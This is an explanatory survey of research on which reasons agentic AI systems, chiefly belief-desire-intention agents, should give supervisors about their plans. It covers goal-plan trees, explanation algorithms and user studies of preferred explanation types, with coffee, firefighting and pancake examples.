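# What reasons agentic AI systems should report to human supervisors about their plans

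## Plans, goals and reasons in an artificial agent

An agentic AI system, or agent, is a program that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses each action based on what has happened so far. Organisations that use agents usually keep a person, the supervisor, in charge of them. The supervisor can approve, correct or stop what the agent does, and is responsible for the result. Much of what a supervisor knows about an agent comes from its reports. A report is any statement the agent makes, before, during or after an action, about its actions or plans and the reasons for them. Research on which reasons reports should give draws on the philosophy of action and on psychologists' studies of how people explain behaviour. It also draws on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) approach to programming agents, which took its main concepts from the philosophy of action.

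### One action, four reasons

A single action usually has several true explanations. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues give the example of Jo, an academic visiting another university who wants coffee. The kitchen machine is free, but it makes bad coffee and requires a staff card. Ann, a colleague, has a good pod machine in her office. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee. They model Jo's decision-making as a BDI program, which sends him to the shop, and someone then asks why he paid there. The explanation the program generates has four parts: he had money; the shop had the best coffee, and quality mattered most to him; he had to pay to get the coffee; and he wanted coffee from the shop.

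All four are true together, but they are not equally useful to everyone. Suppose a purchasing agent did the same with an employer's money and a supervisor had to approve the payment. If she doubts that the budget covers it, she needs the first part, which states a belief she can check. If she thinks the agent spends too freely, she needs to see that it ranks quality above cost, and the belief may not help her even if it is correct. The goal would show her whether the agent has understood the assignment, and the next step would show her what her approval will lead to.

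*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of more than 250 social science publications, concluded that people rarely expect a complete account of an event's causes and normally pick out one or two. So although the agent could always give all four, somebody has to choose which to report, and it helps to know first what kind of thing a reason is.

### What counts as a reason

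Modern discussion starts from a 1963 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson. He held that a person's "primary reason" for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a light switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. In conversation she would mention only the want or the belief, since the listener can supply the other. An agent's report can also give only one of the two, provided that the supervisor can supply the other.

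Davidson's second claim was that reasons are causes. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes his key observation that someone may have a good reason to do something, and do it, but for a different reason. Jo might like good coffee but go to the shop with the best coffee only because it is the nearest. The quality of the coffee would then justify the trip without explaining it. By the same standard, an AI system's report is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the action. However, causation alone is not enough to make an action intentional, and in 1963 Davidson proposed it only as a necessary condition. In a later paper he described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, yet he did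 not let go intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about how beliefs and desires must cause a movement for it to be intentional.

Davidson's original account also had a gap, which he later acknowledged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) points out that a person can intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, when there is no action yet for the intention to explain. Michael Bratman built his theory around such intentions, treating them as elements of partial plans that shape later reasoning (Bratman, 1987). *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for software.

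They started from the fact that deliberation takes time, during which the world may change. Committing to a plan saves some of that time. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and arranges the rest of the day on the assumption that she will be there. For this to work, her plans must be fairly stable, though she should drop them if circumstances change enough. They should also be partial. She can decide to pick up a book at the bookshop and leave the route and the choice of credit card for later.

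Both features affect what an agent can truthfully report. A partial plan has gaps, so an accurate statement of what the agent will do next week has gaps too. Stability affects how the agent can explain why it didn't choose an option. In the 1988 design, a filter discards options that conflict with plans the agent has already adopted, unless a separate override mechanism flags them for further consideration. The agent never weighs the discarded options, so if a supervisor asks about one, the true answer is that an earlier commitment ruled it out, not that the agent preferred another option.

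### Reasons, causal histories and enabling factors

The psychologist Bertram Malle's *F.EX* (2000), a manual for classifying ordinary people's explanations of behaviour, defines reasons as the mental states that a person had, and took into account, when deciding to act. Malle divides them into desires, beliefs and valuings. A desire can be fulfilled (Anne watered the plants because she wanted them to thrive), and a belief can be true or false (she brought no gift because she thought Ben would bring it). Valuings are likings, attitudes and the like ("I enjoy skiing"), which can't be fulfilled or be true or false. Winikoff and colleagues use "valuing" more specifically, to mean a statement that the agent preferred one option to another, and this is the sense that matters for agent reports.

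Some explanations of an intentional action do not give the agent's reason for it. Knobe and Malle describe Jessie, who punishes her son. Her reason may have been the thought "my son broke the window; therefore I should punish him". An observer might instead explain the punishment by saying that she is a tyrant. That may well be why she reasons as she does, but she did not think "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son". Malle calls such a factor a causal history of a reason. The closest equivalent in software is probably how developers wrote or trained the agent, and an engineer repairing the agent may care more about that than about any reason it had.

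Malle's remaining category, the enabling factor, explains how an action was possible. For example, saying that Phoebe got all her work done because she drank a lot of coffee explains how she managed to finish, but not why she was trying to.

The term "enabling condition" is easily confused with Malle's "enabling factor". In writing about agent reports, an enabling condition is the belief that allowed or triggered an action, and Malle would class such a belief as a reason. Two of his examples show the difference. Anne refuses a salesman's offer because she has no money. Her belief that she has no money is a reason, because she took it into account. Mary buys a new car because she borrowed money. The loan is an enabling factor, because it explains how she managed the purchase but doesn't explain why she wanted a car. Jo's having money is a reason, like Anne's lack of it, because the program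 checks whether he has any before it selects the shop.

### From event to action

"BDI" is the name of several things at once. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, distinguishes Bratman's philosophy, a formal logic that Rao and Georgeff developed from it, and a family of programming systems. A BDI agent is a program of this last kind: it chooses actions from explicitly stored beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans it has committed to). Its programmer supplies a library of plans. Each has a trigger, a context condition that states when the plan is usable, and a body that lists the steps. The program then repeats a cycle:

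1. An event arrives, such as a new goal or a change in the agent's beliefs about its surroundings.
2. The program finds the plans whose trigger matches the event and keeps those whose context condition holds, so far as its current beliefs go.
3. It selects one of these and adopts it. What was a recipe in the library is now an intention.
4. It executes the steps of the body. Where a step is itself a goal, that goal counts as a new event, and the cycle runs again one level down.

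In Jo's case the event is the goal of getting coffee, and three plans match it. Ann is out, so the program rules out the office plan at the second step. It ranks the shop above the kitchen and adopts the shop plan, so Jo walks to the shop, pays and collects his coffee. A plan can also fail midway. If Ann is in when Jo sets off for her office but has left for a meeting by the time he arrives, the program returns to the point of choice and tries another plan. Jo still ends up at the shop, but part of the explanation is now that he tried to get pod coffee and could not.

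Bratman and his co-authors used "plan" only for what the agent has adopted, and called the library's contents "recipes". Programmers tend to use one word for both. The difference matters in a report because the library contains many things that the agent knows how to do but does not intend to do.

### A small goal-plan tree

Since goals call plans and plans contain further goals, an agent's options form a tree. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives a formal definition of this goal-plan tree. A node is either an action, with a name, a pre-condition and a post-condition, or a goal, with a name, a type and at least one child. Each child of a goal has a condition attached. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, work with much the same structure, and use the errand of buying ingredients as one of their illustrations.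 Here it is with some invented branches and beliefs:

- Buy ingredients (seq)
  - Take money
  - Go to the shop (one), given the belief that the shop is open
    - Cycle to the shop, given the belief that the road is dry
    - Drive to the shop, given the belief that the car is free
  - Fill the basket (all)
    - Pick up flour
    - Pick up eggs
  - Deal with shortages (if)
    - Ask an assistant, given the belief that a shelf is empty
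  - Pay

The word in brackets gives the action structure, which is how an action relates to its siblings under the parent goal. Under *seq* the agent does every action in a fixed order, starting with getting money and ending with paying. Under *all* it does every action in any order, so it can get the flour or the eggs first. Under *one* it chooses a single option. Under *if* it acts only when a condition holds, so on most trips it doesn't ask an assistant. Winikoff has no separate *if* type, because conditions are already attached to the children. He splits *one* into variants, according to whether the program checks the options in a set order and whether they exclude one another.

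Harbers and her co-authors also supplied the labels that much of the later argument needs. They locate a reason by its distance from the action. For "cycle to the shop" the labels work out like this:

| Label | What it refers to | The reason in this case |
|---|---|---|
| G+1 | Parent goal, directly above the action | To go to the shop |
| G+2 | The goal one level higher | To buy ingredients |
| B+1 | Enabling condition of the action | The road is dry |
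| B+2 | The belief one level higher | The shop is open |
| Gnext | Next step, the goal or action that follows | To fill the basket |

This scheme has no label for a valuing, such as a preference for cycling over driving. The tree as drawn does not contain valuings either. It records that both options exist and when each is usable, so a designer who wants the agent to report preferences also has to store them.

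The labels also depend on how the designer drew the tree. Harbers and colleagues give the example of a character in a training simulation who goes to the head officer and reports new information. A designer can make going and reporting two consecutive steps, or make reporting the goal and going the means to it. The character behaves the same way in both cases, but its reason for going, "because I want to report", is a next step in the first tree and a parent goal in the second. A finding that people prefer one label to another therefore partly reflects the modeller's habits.

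### When the plan is text

A planning language model agent is a language model that writes a plan in words or code and carries it out with tools, such as a search engine or a command line. Its plan can look much like the tree above, with numbered steps and a "because" after each, but the resemblance is only in the text. When a BDI agent reports that it had money, the sentence can come from a stored belief that the program tested before acting. A language model produces the sentence the same way it produces the rest of its text, and the sentence need not come from a stored goal or belief. It may still be accurate, but there is no list of beliefs to check it against. A reader can label the sentence B+1 from its content, but has to establish its connection with the action by other means.

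### Announcing a plan and explaining an action

An agent can give the same reason before or after it acts. "I will go to the shop, because Ann is out" announces a plan, while "I went to the shop because Ann was out" explains an action. Philosophers draw roughly this distinction between an intention for the future and the intention with which someone acts. A sincere announcement can still turn out wrong because the plan was partial or the world changed, but it reaches the supervisor while she can still refuse. An explanation reaches her after the agent has acted and any money has been spent, so she can only correct what follows.

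Explaining an action and stating a plan are hard to separate while the action is under way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe saw no sharp difference between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" as answers to the question "Why are you doing B?". A next-step reason such as "I am going to the shop to buy coffee" both explains the walk and states the plan to buy coffee.

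Most user studies have tested explanations of actions already taken. In the three studies that Harbers and colleagues describe, a total of 58 people supplied, selected or rated explanations for actions in a training scenario, mainly according to how useful they would be for learning the task. In the first of two surveys by Winikoff and colleagues, 109 people read about a choice of coffee already made and ranked five explanations of it. Winikoff's formal definition also covers only actions in the trace, the record of what the agent did, and for anything else the answer is "I didn't". No participant in these studies had to approve or stop a plan. The results concern which reasons people prefer or judge helpful for learning, and a supervisor reviewing a bad plan might need a different reason from the one she would rank first.

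## How a belief-desire-intention agent works out the reasons for an action

To explain an action, a BDI agent needs a record of what it did and believed at each step and a goal-plan tree that shows where the action belonged. Researchers have built several kinds of explainer from these, which differ in how much of the tree they use and how much the programmer has to write beforehand.

### Picking one element of the tree

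Harbers and colleagues built a program that explains the actions of characters in training simulations. Each character logs its beliefs and goals while the simulation runs. When a trainee asks about an action, the program finds it in the goal hierarchy and uses a fixed pattern to select an element such as the parent goal (G+1) or the enabling condition (B+1). A pattern can also combine the two. Winikoff and colleagues give an example of such an answer for the coffee scenario: "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room."

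The method takes little computation and gives short answers. But the patterns only cover what is above the action in the tree or comes after it, so a supervisor can't learn from them why the agent didn't choose the shop. Winikoff also objects that fixed patterns are not a general algorithm, and that Harbers and her co-authors did not connect them with the evidence on how people explain their own behaviour.

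### Collecting every reason

In 2021 Winikoff and colleagues published a function that goes to the other extreme. Given an action, a goal-plan tree and a trace, it collects every factor that bears on the action. Winikoff restated it more compactly in 2026. He writes D:N for a desire (the agent was pursuing goal N), B:C for a belief (condition C held) and V:M<N for a valuing (the agent preferred N to M). The answer to "why did you do X?", for a trace T, is the union of five sets. Slightly simplified, they are:

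```
E(X,T) =  { D:N        | N is a goal above X, of type all or seq }
       ∪  { B:c        | c is a pre-condition of X, or of an action
                         before X in T, and no step that had to
                         come earlier achieved c }
       ∪  { B:cond(N)  | N is X, or a node above X }
       ∪  { B:¬cond(M) | M was an option at a choice above X,
                         and its condition failed }
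       ∪  { V:M<N      | the agent took N at a choice above X,
                         although the condition of M held }
```

"Above" means anywhere on the path from X up to the root of the tree.

The first line gives the agent's goals, except any goal that only offers a choice. Winikoff leaves out such a goal because it is less informative than the option under it. For example, "I want to get office coffee" already implies "I want to get coffee".

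The answer includes the pre-conditions of X and of earlier actions because the agent could not have reached X without them. The function removes any that earlier steps of the plan brought about. For example, an agent has to be at the shop to collect its coffee there, but it walked there earlier in the same plan, so mentioning this would add nothing. The third line covers the conditions attached to the branches the agent took. For instance, the agent could use the shop plan because it had money.

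The factors so far explain how the agent was able to do X, and the remaining two lines explain why it chose X. For each option the agent rejected at each choice on the path, the function reports the conditions that failed if the option was unusable ("Ann was not in her office"), or a valuing if the agent could have used it.

The two lines about choices apply in full only to the plain type of choice, *one*. If the program checks the options in a set order (type *sone*), the function reports only the failed conditions of options before the chosen one, because the program never checked the later ones. If the options exclude each other (type *xone*), the function reports no failed conditions, because the truth of one condition implies that the others were false. Neither *sone* nor *xone* produces valuings, because the program never has more than one candidate to choose from.

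The line for valuings infers a preference from the fact that the agent passed over an option it could have taken, rather than looking up a stored preference. This inference is sound only if the program selects by preference. If the program picked at random among the usable plans, the function would still report that the agent preferred the one it took.

### Why did you get your own card?

Winikoff's worked example follows an agent that, unlike Jo, ends up in the kitchen. The relevant part of its tree looks like this:

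- getCoffee (one)
  - getKitchenCoffee (seq), given staffCardAvailable
    - getStaffCard (one)
      - getOwnCard, given ownCard
      - getOthersCard, given colleagueAvailable
    - goto(kitchen)
    - getCoffee(kitchen)
  - getOfficeCoffee (seq), given AnnInOffice
  - getShopCoffee (seq), given haveMoney

The agent has its own staff card and some money. A colleague's card is also available, but Ann is out. The trace contains three actions: getOwnCard, goto(kitchen) and getCoffee(kitchen). Someone asks why the agent did getOwnCard.

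The goals above getOwnCard are getStaffCard, getKitchenCoffee and getCoffee. The function drops getStaffCard and getCoffee because they only offer a choice, which leaves D:getKitchenCoffee. The pre-condition of getOwnCard, ownCard, is also the condition on its branch, but the reasons form a set, so B:ownCard appears only once. No action came before getOwnCard, so there are no other pre-conditions to collect. The next condition up the path is on the kitchen plan, and it adds B:staffCardAvailable.

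The path runs through two choices. At the lower one, the agent could have borrowed a colleague's card and did not, which gives V:getOthersCard<getOwnCard. At the upper one, the office plan was unusable, which gives B:¬AnnInOffice, and the shop plan was usable, which gives V:getShopCoffee<getKitchenCoffee. The answer therefore has six factors:

| Factor | In English |
|---|---|
| D:getKitchenCoffee | I wanted to get coffee from the kitchen |
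| B:ownCard | I had a card of my own |
| B:staffCardAvailable | A staff card was available |
| B:¬AnnInOffice | Ann was not in her office |
| V:getOthersCard<getOwnCard | I preferred using my own card to using a colleague's |
| V:getShopCoffee<getKitchenCoffee | I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee |

If the question is about the last action instead, taking the coffee, the same rules give five factors. The machine requires the agent to have a card and to be in the kitchen, but earlier steps achieved both, so neither appears. The belief that it had its own card stays, because that was a pre-condition of an earlier action which no step had brought about. The preference for its own card disappears, since the choice between cards is no longer on the path. (The 2021 version works down from the root and visits every branch in which the agent did something before the action in question, so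 it also picks up choices made in those branches.)

Under the fixed patterns, a G+1 report for getOwnCard would give its parent goal, getStaffCard, as the reason: "because I wanted a staff card". The general function leaves out that reason. Winikoff's argument for dropping choice goals works well when the option below is itself a goal, as with kitchen coffee, but less well when the option is the action that the person asked about. She already knows that the agent fetched its own card, but she may not know that the kitchen machine needs a staff card, and she can't learn this directly from any of the six factors.

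The last factor also doesn't explain why anyone would prefer kitchen coffee. The 2021 version addresses this by annotating each option with its quality, cost and distance. Kitchen coffee is marked "bad" for quality and "none" for cost, while shop coffee is marked "very good" and "high". The programmer states how much each attribute matters, and a second algorithm turns the comparison into English. If quality usually matters most but other attributes can override it, Winikoff and colleagues have the agent say that it accepted poorer coffee "because it was cheaper and closer than the other option". That sentence is more useful than a bare preference to a supervisor who thinks the agent is weighing cost wrongly.

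People's rankings of such explanations suggest that they do not want all six reasons for fetching a card. Winikoff's 2026 paper adds a filter for questions of the form "why X instead of F?", which cuts the six to two when the alternative is a colleague's card.

### Preparation and failure

The 2021 function can also return two kinds of factor that are missing from the five sets. One is the preparatory link, "I did this in order to be able to do that later". It corresponds roughly to the next-step reason (Gnext) but is stricter, because the later action must require something that the earlier one brings about, and must never occur without the earlier one before it. Walking to the kitchen meets both conditions, since the coffee machine requires the agent to be in the kitchen and the agent always walks there before using it. Links can form chains, so a step can prepare for another one several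 steps later.

Getting one's own card is a more complicated case. A colleague's card would also have worked the machine, so the agent could have had kitchen coffee without fetching its own. On a strict reading, the link therefore starts from the goal of getting a staff card, not from the action of getting one's own. Winikoff and colleagues allow links between goals, which they work out by pooling the pre- and post-conditions of each goal's children. This restores the information that the machine needs a card.

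The other additional factor is a failed attempt. When an action fails, its parent goal also fails if that parent is a *seq* or *all* goal. The failure moves up the tree until it reaches a choice, where the program tries a different option. The function ignores failed nodes in all its other rules and adds one factor of the form "I tried N but it failed". In Jo's case, this is his wasted trip to Ann's office. Without this factor, a supervisor would think the shop was his first choice.

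### Enabling an action and making it necessary

Preparatory links closely resemble causal links in automated planning. A causal link (A, e, B) means that action A brings about a fact e, action B has e as a pre-condition, and nothing between them undoes e. Several robot explainers turn such a link into a sentence of the form "the robot does A to achieve e, which enables B." Lindner and Olz, in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, object that this confuses enabling an action with requiring it.

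Their example is a robot that has to serve a coke from the fridge and also keep coke in the fridge at all times. The fridge holds only one coke, so serving it empties the fridge, and an empty fridge is a precondition of refilling it. This creates a causal link from serving to refilling, so the robot explains that it served the coke in order to refill the fridge later. But the empty fridge was a side effect that the robot then had to repair. Chaining the links produces an even worse explanation, that serving the coke achieves the goal of having coke in the fridge.

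Lindner and Olz separate the two roles with a counterfactual test. They call a fact that holds just before action A a "demander" of A if, had the fact been false at that moment, the robot could still have reached its goal with the rest of the plan, leaving out A and perhaps some later steps. A demander makes the action necessary. A pre-condition that isn't a demander is a proper enabler. In the example, the empty fridge is a demander because a full fridge would have made refilling unnecessary, so the robot can say that serving the coke "requires" refilling the fridge.

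The test also finds connections that causal links miss. If a robot brushes past someone and then apologises, it apologises because it came too close. But a robot can apologise at any time, so the apology has no pre-condition and no causal link leads to it.

A program can find causal links quickly, but deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on long plans in the worst case. Calculating the reasons and wording them took 120 milliseconds for the three-step plan in the paper's demonstration. The paper acknowledges that plain causal links work well enough in many domains.

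The objection is aimed at task planners, but it applies to goal-plan trees too. If serving and refilling are placed in order under one *seq* goal, both conditions for a preparatory link hold, and the BDI agent gives the same odd answer as the robot. The 2026 function has the reverse problem. If someone asks why the agent refilled the fridge, the function deletes the pre-condition "there is no coke in the fridge" because an earlier step brought it about, yet most people would give that as the reason. The function keeps it only if the programmer also attached it to the refilling branch as a condition. This matters for supervision because many of the steps a supervisor would ask about, such as undoing a change or notifying someone, are repairs of this sort.

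### Actions that happen more than once

The 2021 function works on an abstract tree in which each action appears only once, but real agents repeat actions. A cleaning robot picks up garbage many times, for reasons that differ in detail, and a plan may call itself. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches a time to every factor, and each question specifies both an action and a time. The explainer works from a trace of the plans the agent actually adopted and the beliefs it held at each step.

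They also make explanation part of the language agents use to communicate. One agent sends an "AskWhy" message, suspends its task, and resumes it when the "TellWhy" reply arrives. The reply is a set of factors, which another program can process or turn into sentences for a person.

In the case study, a robot checks a series of locations. It finds nothing at time 1 and moves on, then picks up garbage at time 2. The published excerpt from the answer to "why did you pick up garbage at time 2?" lists eight factors. Five are goals, such as taking the garbage and carrying it away. The other three are that there was no garbage at time 1, that there was garbage at time 2, and that the plan for moving on was therefore unusable at time 2.

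None of the eight is a valuing, although an earlier example in the same paper has such a robot say that it preferred taking garbage to the bin over exploring further. The difference arises because Jason, the agent programming language used in the paper, tries plans in the order they appear in the program and takes the first usable one. The explainer therefore reports a preference only if the programmer has supplied extra preference information. This avoids the unsafe inference in the general function, but a supervisor who asks an ordinary Jason agent what it prefers will get no answer.

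The prototype is not yet fully automated. For the case study, the researchers translated the robot's trace by hand into the format the explainer reads, though they say the automatic log already contains the necessary information.

### Asking further

An agent can also start with a short answer and let the person ask for more, instead of listing many factors to make sure the right reason is included. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, built a prototype that does this for Gwendolen, another BDI language. The interpreter logs events such as perceiving something, selecting a plan or acting. To explain an event, the program finds the earlier event that led to it. The agent acted because it had selected a plan containing that action, and it selected the plan because it believed the plan's condition was met and something had triggered the plan. The explanation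 stops there by default. If the robot lifted some rubble partly because it believed it was at position (5, 5), the user can click on that belief to find out where it came from.

An agent often works on several tasks in turn, so the previous log entry may be unrelated to the action being explained. Koeman and colleagues therefore number each intention and follow only entries with the same number as the action. They also leave out one reason that earlier debugging tools gave, that the plan's preceding steps had succeeded, because they expect that end users would not consider it part of an explanation. They have little evidence about users. They showed sample explanations for a drone that inspects oil rigs to the developers of its software, who said the intended users would find them useful, but no inspector had tried them.

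To use the button, a person has to know what to ask about next. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) describes a dialogue that doesn't require this, in which two sides search for the point where their accounts differ. Each side has its own account of which plans the agent has, their order of priority, and what the agent perceived and when. One side asks why an action did or didn't occur. The other names the plan it thinks was running, or asks why the first side expected something else. They then go back through the beliefs behind the plan and the sources of those beliefs, accepting or disputing each one.

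In one example, a planetary rover has stopped at a waypoint, and the questioner asks why it did not drive on at time 17. Both agree that the rover was at the waypoint and had the goal of reaching its final location. The questioner believes the terrain was safe from time 6 to time 16, but the rover answers that it perceived unsafe terrain at time 15. The search ends there because it has found their disagreement. In another example, an inspection robot checked storage barrels when the questioner expected it to check a wall. They agree on all the facts but differ on the choice of action because the robot's plan library ranks barrels above walls.

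Dennis and Oren prove that every such dialogue ends, because each time it continues it goes back to an earlier moment, and there is a first moment. The number of moves is at most proportional to g × T × k, where g is the number of beliefs in a plan's condition, T the number of time points and k the number of plans. They also prove that if the two sides disagree about an action, some dialogue will reveal a difference in plans, priorities or perceptions that explains the disagreement. That dialogue may reveal only one difference, so people with several misunderstandings need to run it again.

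This is attractive for a supervisor because the answer consists of the one thing that she or the agent had wrong. But the "human" in the published examples is a second software agent, and the proofs assume that both participants remember their beliefs and apply the rules of the programming language without error. Few supervisors could do that, or state their expectations as a list of plans with priorities. Dennis and Oren leave fallible participants for future work.

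### Reports at different levels

The person who maintains an agent and the person who answers for what it does need explanations in different terms. In *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) generate explanations at three levels from one log. The implementation level, for developers, lists events in Jason's reasoning cycle, such as a message received or an intention suspended. The design level, for the agent's designers, describes the same run in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions. The domain level, for end users, would describe it in terms of the job.

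Each level has its own list of events, a rule for which event explains which, and a mapping that builds its events from those of the level below. At the implementation level, an event's explanation is the nearest goal within the same intention. At the design level, it is the event's nearest cause, so a new intention explains an action and a new goal explains the intention. The prototype covers these two levels. The domain level, where most supervisors would want their reports, is future work.

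The ladder of intentions, a framework by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, sorts questions about an agent's behaviour into levels. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes the ladder as running from the designer's intentions at the top to the executed action at the bottom, with each level containing the causes of the level below. At the bottom, a person asks why the agent chose this action and why it believed the action would serve its plan. One level up, she asks why the agent was following that plan and why it believed the plan would fulfil its desires. Above that, she asks why it put one desire before another. A supervisor who objects to an answer can then tell whether she is objecting to the action, the plan or the priorities.

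Montese's own work tries to answer such questions for agents that have no stored goals to read, such as self-driving cars. An analyst lists desires the car might have, and a program estimates from recorded drives how likely each action is in each situation and what follows from it. The "intention" to fulfil a desire is then the summed probability of all the paths from the present situation to one in which the car fulfils it. This permits reports like "the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions". Montese points out that this probability is high both when the car is pursuing the desire and when the desire is merely easy to fulfil. She proposes comparing it with the highest value the car could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. Even so, these reasons are estimated from outside, whereas a BDI explainer reads them from the agent's program.

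### What the programmer has to supply

| Design | What has to exist before the agent can explain itself |
|---|---|
| Fixed patterns (Harbers and colleagues) | A goal hierarchy, a log of beliefs and goals, and a decision on which element to return |
| General function (Winikoff and colleagues) | A tree with typed goals, a condition for each option, pre- and post-conditions for each action, and preferences with the attributes behind them |
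| Enabling and requiring (Lindner and Olz) | Pre-conditions and effects of every action, the starting situation and the goal |
| *AgentSpeaX* | A time-stamped trace and distinct names for steps that occur in several plans; pre- and post-conditions and preferences if the answers are to include them |
| "Why?" button (Koeman and colleagues) | An interpreter that logs events, and a dictionary that turns the program's terms into English |
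| Trace dialogue (Dennis and Oren) | A ranked plan library and a trace, plus the other participant's version of both |
| Three levels (Yan and colleagues) | A logger and the mappings between levels; for the domain level, use cases or user stories as well |
| Policy graphs (Montese) | Recorded behaviour, a way of dividing it into situations, and a list of possible desires |

The general function gives the fullest answers but needs the most information from the agent program, and ordinary programs don't contain all of it. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues note that standard Jason programs commonly lack pre- and post-conditions for their actions, in which case their explainer leaves out the factors that depend on them. The explanation is still correct, but the supervisor learns the goals and plan conditions and little about what each action needed or changed.

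The programmer also writes the wording. In the oil-rig application, Koeman and colleagues needed a dictionary entry to turn `enactRoute(route2, t2)` into "enact route2 with target t2", and an inspector still wouldn't phrase it that way. A wrong or outdated entry would produce a false sentence from an accurate trace, and nothing in the trace would show the mistake.

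## Goal, enabling condition or next step: which reason people prefer for which action

An explainer that returns one element of the goal-plan tree needs a rule for choosing it. Harbers and colleagues suspected that the right choice depends on the action structure, so a step the agent always performs needs a different reason from one it picks among several options. Their 2010 overview covers three small studies of this idea, two about firefighting and one about making pancakes. In each study, BDI models generated the explanations, and participants judged them mainly on how useful they were for learning a task, not for supervising an agent.

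### Fire on a ship

The first participants were eight Royal Netherlands Navy instructors, all experts in fighting fires on board. Each played a scenario of about 20 minutes in a virtual training system, as the officer in command when a ship is on fire. The researchers then gave them a list of 12 actions by characters in the scenario. The instructors first explained each action in their own words, in a way they thought would help trainees understand it. They then went through the list again and picked the most useful of four ready-made explanations:

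| Reason chosen | *all* (3 actions) | *seq* (9 actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent goal (G+1) | 33% | 51% |
| Goal one level higher (G+2) | 50% | 21% |
| Enabling condition (B+1) | 13% | 28% |
| Belief one level higher (B+2) | 4% | 0% |

The instructors mostly chose goals. They chose the higher goal more often than the parent goal for all three actions, but there were only eight instructors, and the totals were 12 choices to 8.

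People gave a more even mix of goals and beliefs when they explained the actions in their own words. Their 88 explanations contained 62 goals and 52 beliefs, so beliefs made up 46% of the reasons. When they chose from the menu, they picked a belief only about a quarter of the time. The people and the actions were the same, so the format of the question seems to have affected the answer. One likely reason is that a written explanation could contain both a goal and a belief, while the menu made them choose one.

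The menu also had no next-step option (Gnext). Yet *A Study into Preferred Explanations of Virtual Agent Behavior* (Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, 2009), the original account of the study, lists goals that become achievable after an action among the reasons instructors preferred for some actions. The instructors also suggested that an explanation should include other characters' perspectives when the action has important consequences for them. None of the labels covers this, because the tree contains only the agent's own goals and beliefs.

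### Fire in a house

*Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer, 2010) reports a study of 20 people in the position of trainees, who were unfamiliar with the job of a leading firefighter. They read about a house fire and received a list of 16 actions by the leading firefighter. For each action, they chose the explanation that would best help them understand the job. They didn't write their own explanations because the researchers did not expect novices to explain an expert's actions well. Among the explanations offered, the next step replaced the higher belief.

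| Reason chosen | *all* (5 actions) | *one* (4 actions) | *seq* (4 actions) | *if* (3 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent goal (G+1) | 25% | 8% | 43% | 2% |
| Goal one level higher (G+2) | 16% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| Enabling condition (B+1) | 50% | 85% | 34% | 97% |
| Next step (Gnext) | 9% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The novices usually chose the enabling condition when the action depended on circumstances, in 68 of 80 cases for *one* actions and 58 of 60 for *if* actions. For *seq* actions, they chose the parent goal slightly more often than any other reason. Few people chose the next step for any type of action.

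These results make sense if people want to hear what they can't guess. A firefighter performs an *if* action only at some fires, so the condition shows what was special about this one. A *seq* action happens every time, and the belief behind it may only be that the previous step is finished. Harbers and colleagues note that *all* and *seq* actions more often have beliefs like this, about progress through the task, while the conditions of *one* and *if* actions usually concern the surroundings. The novices may therefore have been choosing facts about the fire over facts about progress, and the action structure may have mattered only because it determined which kind of belief they saw.

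### Pancakes

In the third study, *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues chose a task many people already know. Thirty people who could make pancakes first explained 11 of a virtual cook's actions as they would to a student cook. They then rated ready-made explanations of the same actions from 1 to 5 for naturalness and usefulness. Ten people rated only parent goals, ten only enabling conditions and ten only next steps. The average usefulness scores below cover ten of the actions because the overview leaves one out.

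| Reason rated | *all* (3 actions) | *one* (3 actions) | *seq* (4 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent goal (G+1) | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Enabling condition (B+1) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Next step (Gnext) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The cooks rated the parent goal above the enabling condition for every action structure, including *one* actions, for which the novices had overwhelmingly chosen the condition. The next step did well only for *all* actions, where it had the highest score in the table. As Broekens and colleagues had predicted, the best explanation depended on the action structure, though not in the way they had expected.

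Even the best scores are modest. The overview describes them as above "the average of 2.5", but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3. The best reason for *one* actions only reached the midpoint, and the best reason for *seq* actions fell just below it. The question may have lowered the scores, since it asked participants how useful each explanation would be for learning to make pancakes, which they could all do already. One reason may also be too few, since participants often selected both a belief and a goal when they could choose freely.

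The next step probably does well as a reason for *all* actions because of how the tree is structured. An action or goal counts as the next step only if it has to follow the action being explained. No member of an *all* group has to follow another, so the next step is whatever comes after the whole group. Suppose a cook takes out eggs, flour and milk in any order and then mixes the batter. "I took out the eggs because I want to mix the batter" explains what the eggs are for. In a *seq* group, the next step is often just the next item on the list. "I washed my hands because I want to take out the eggs" is much less helpful than "I greased the pan because I want to pour in the batter."

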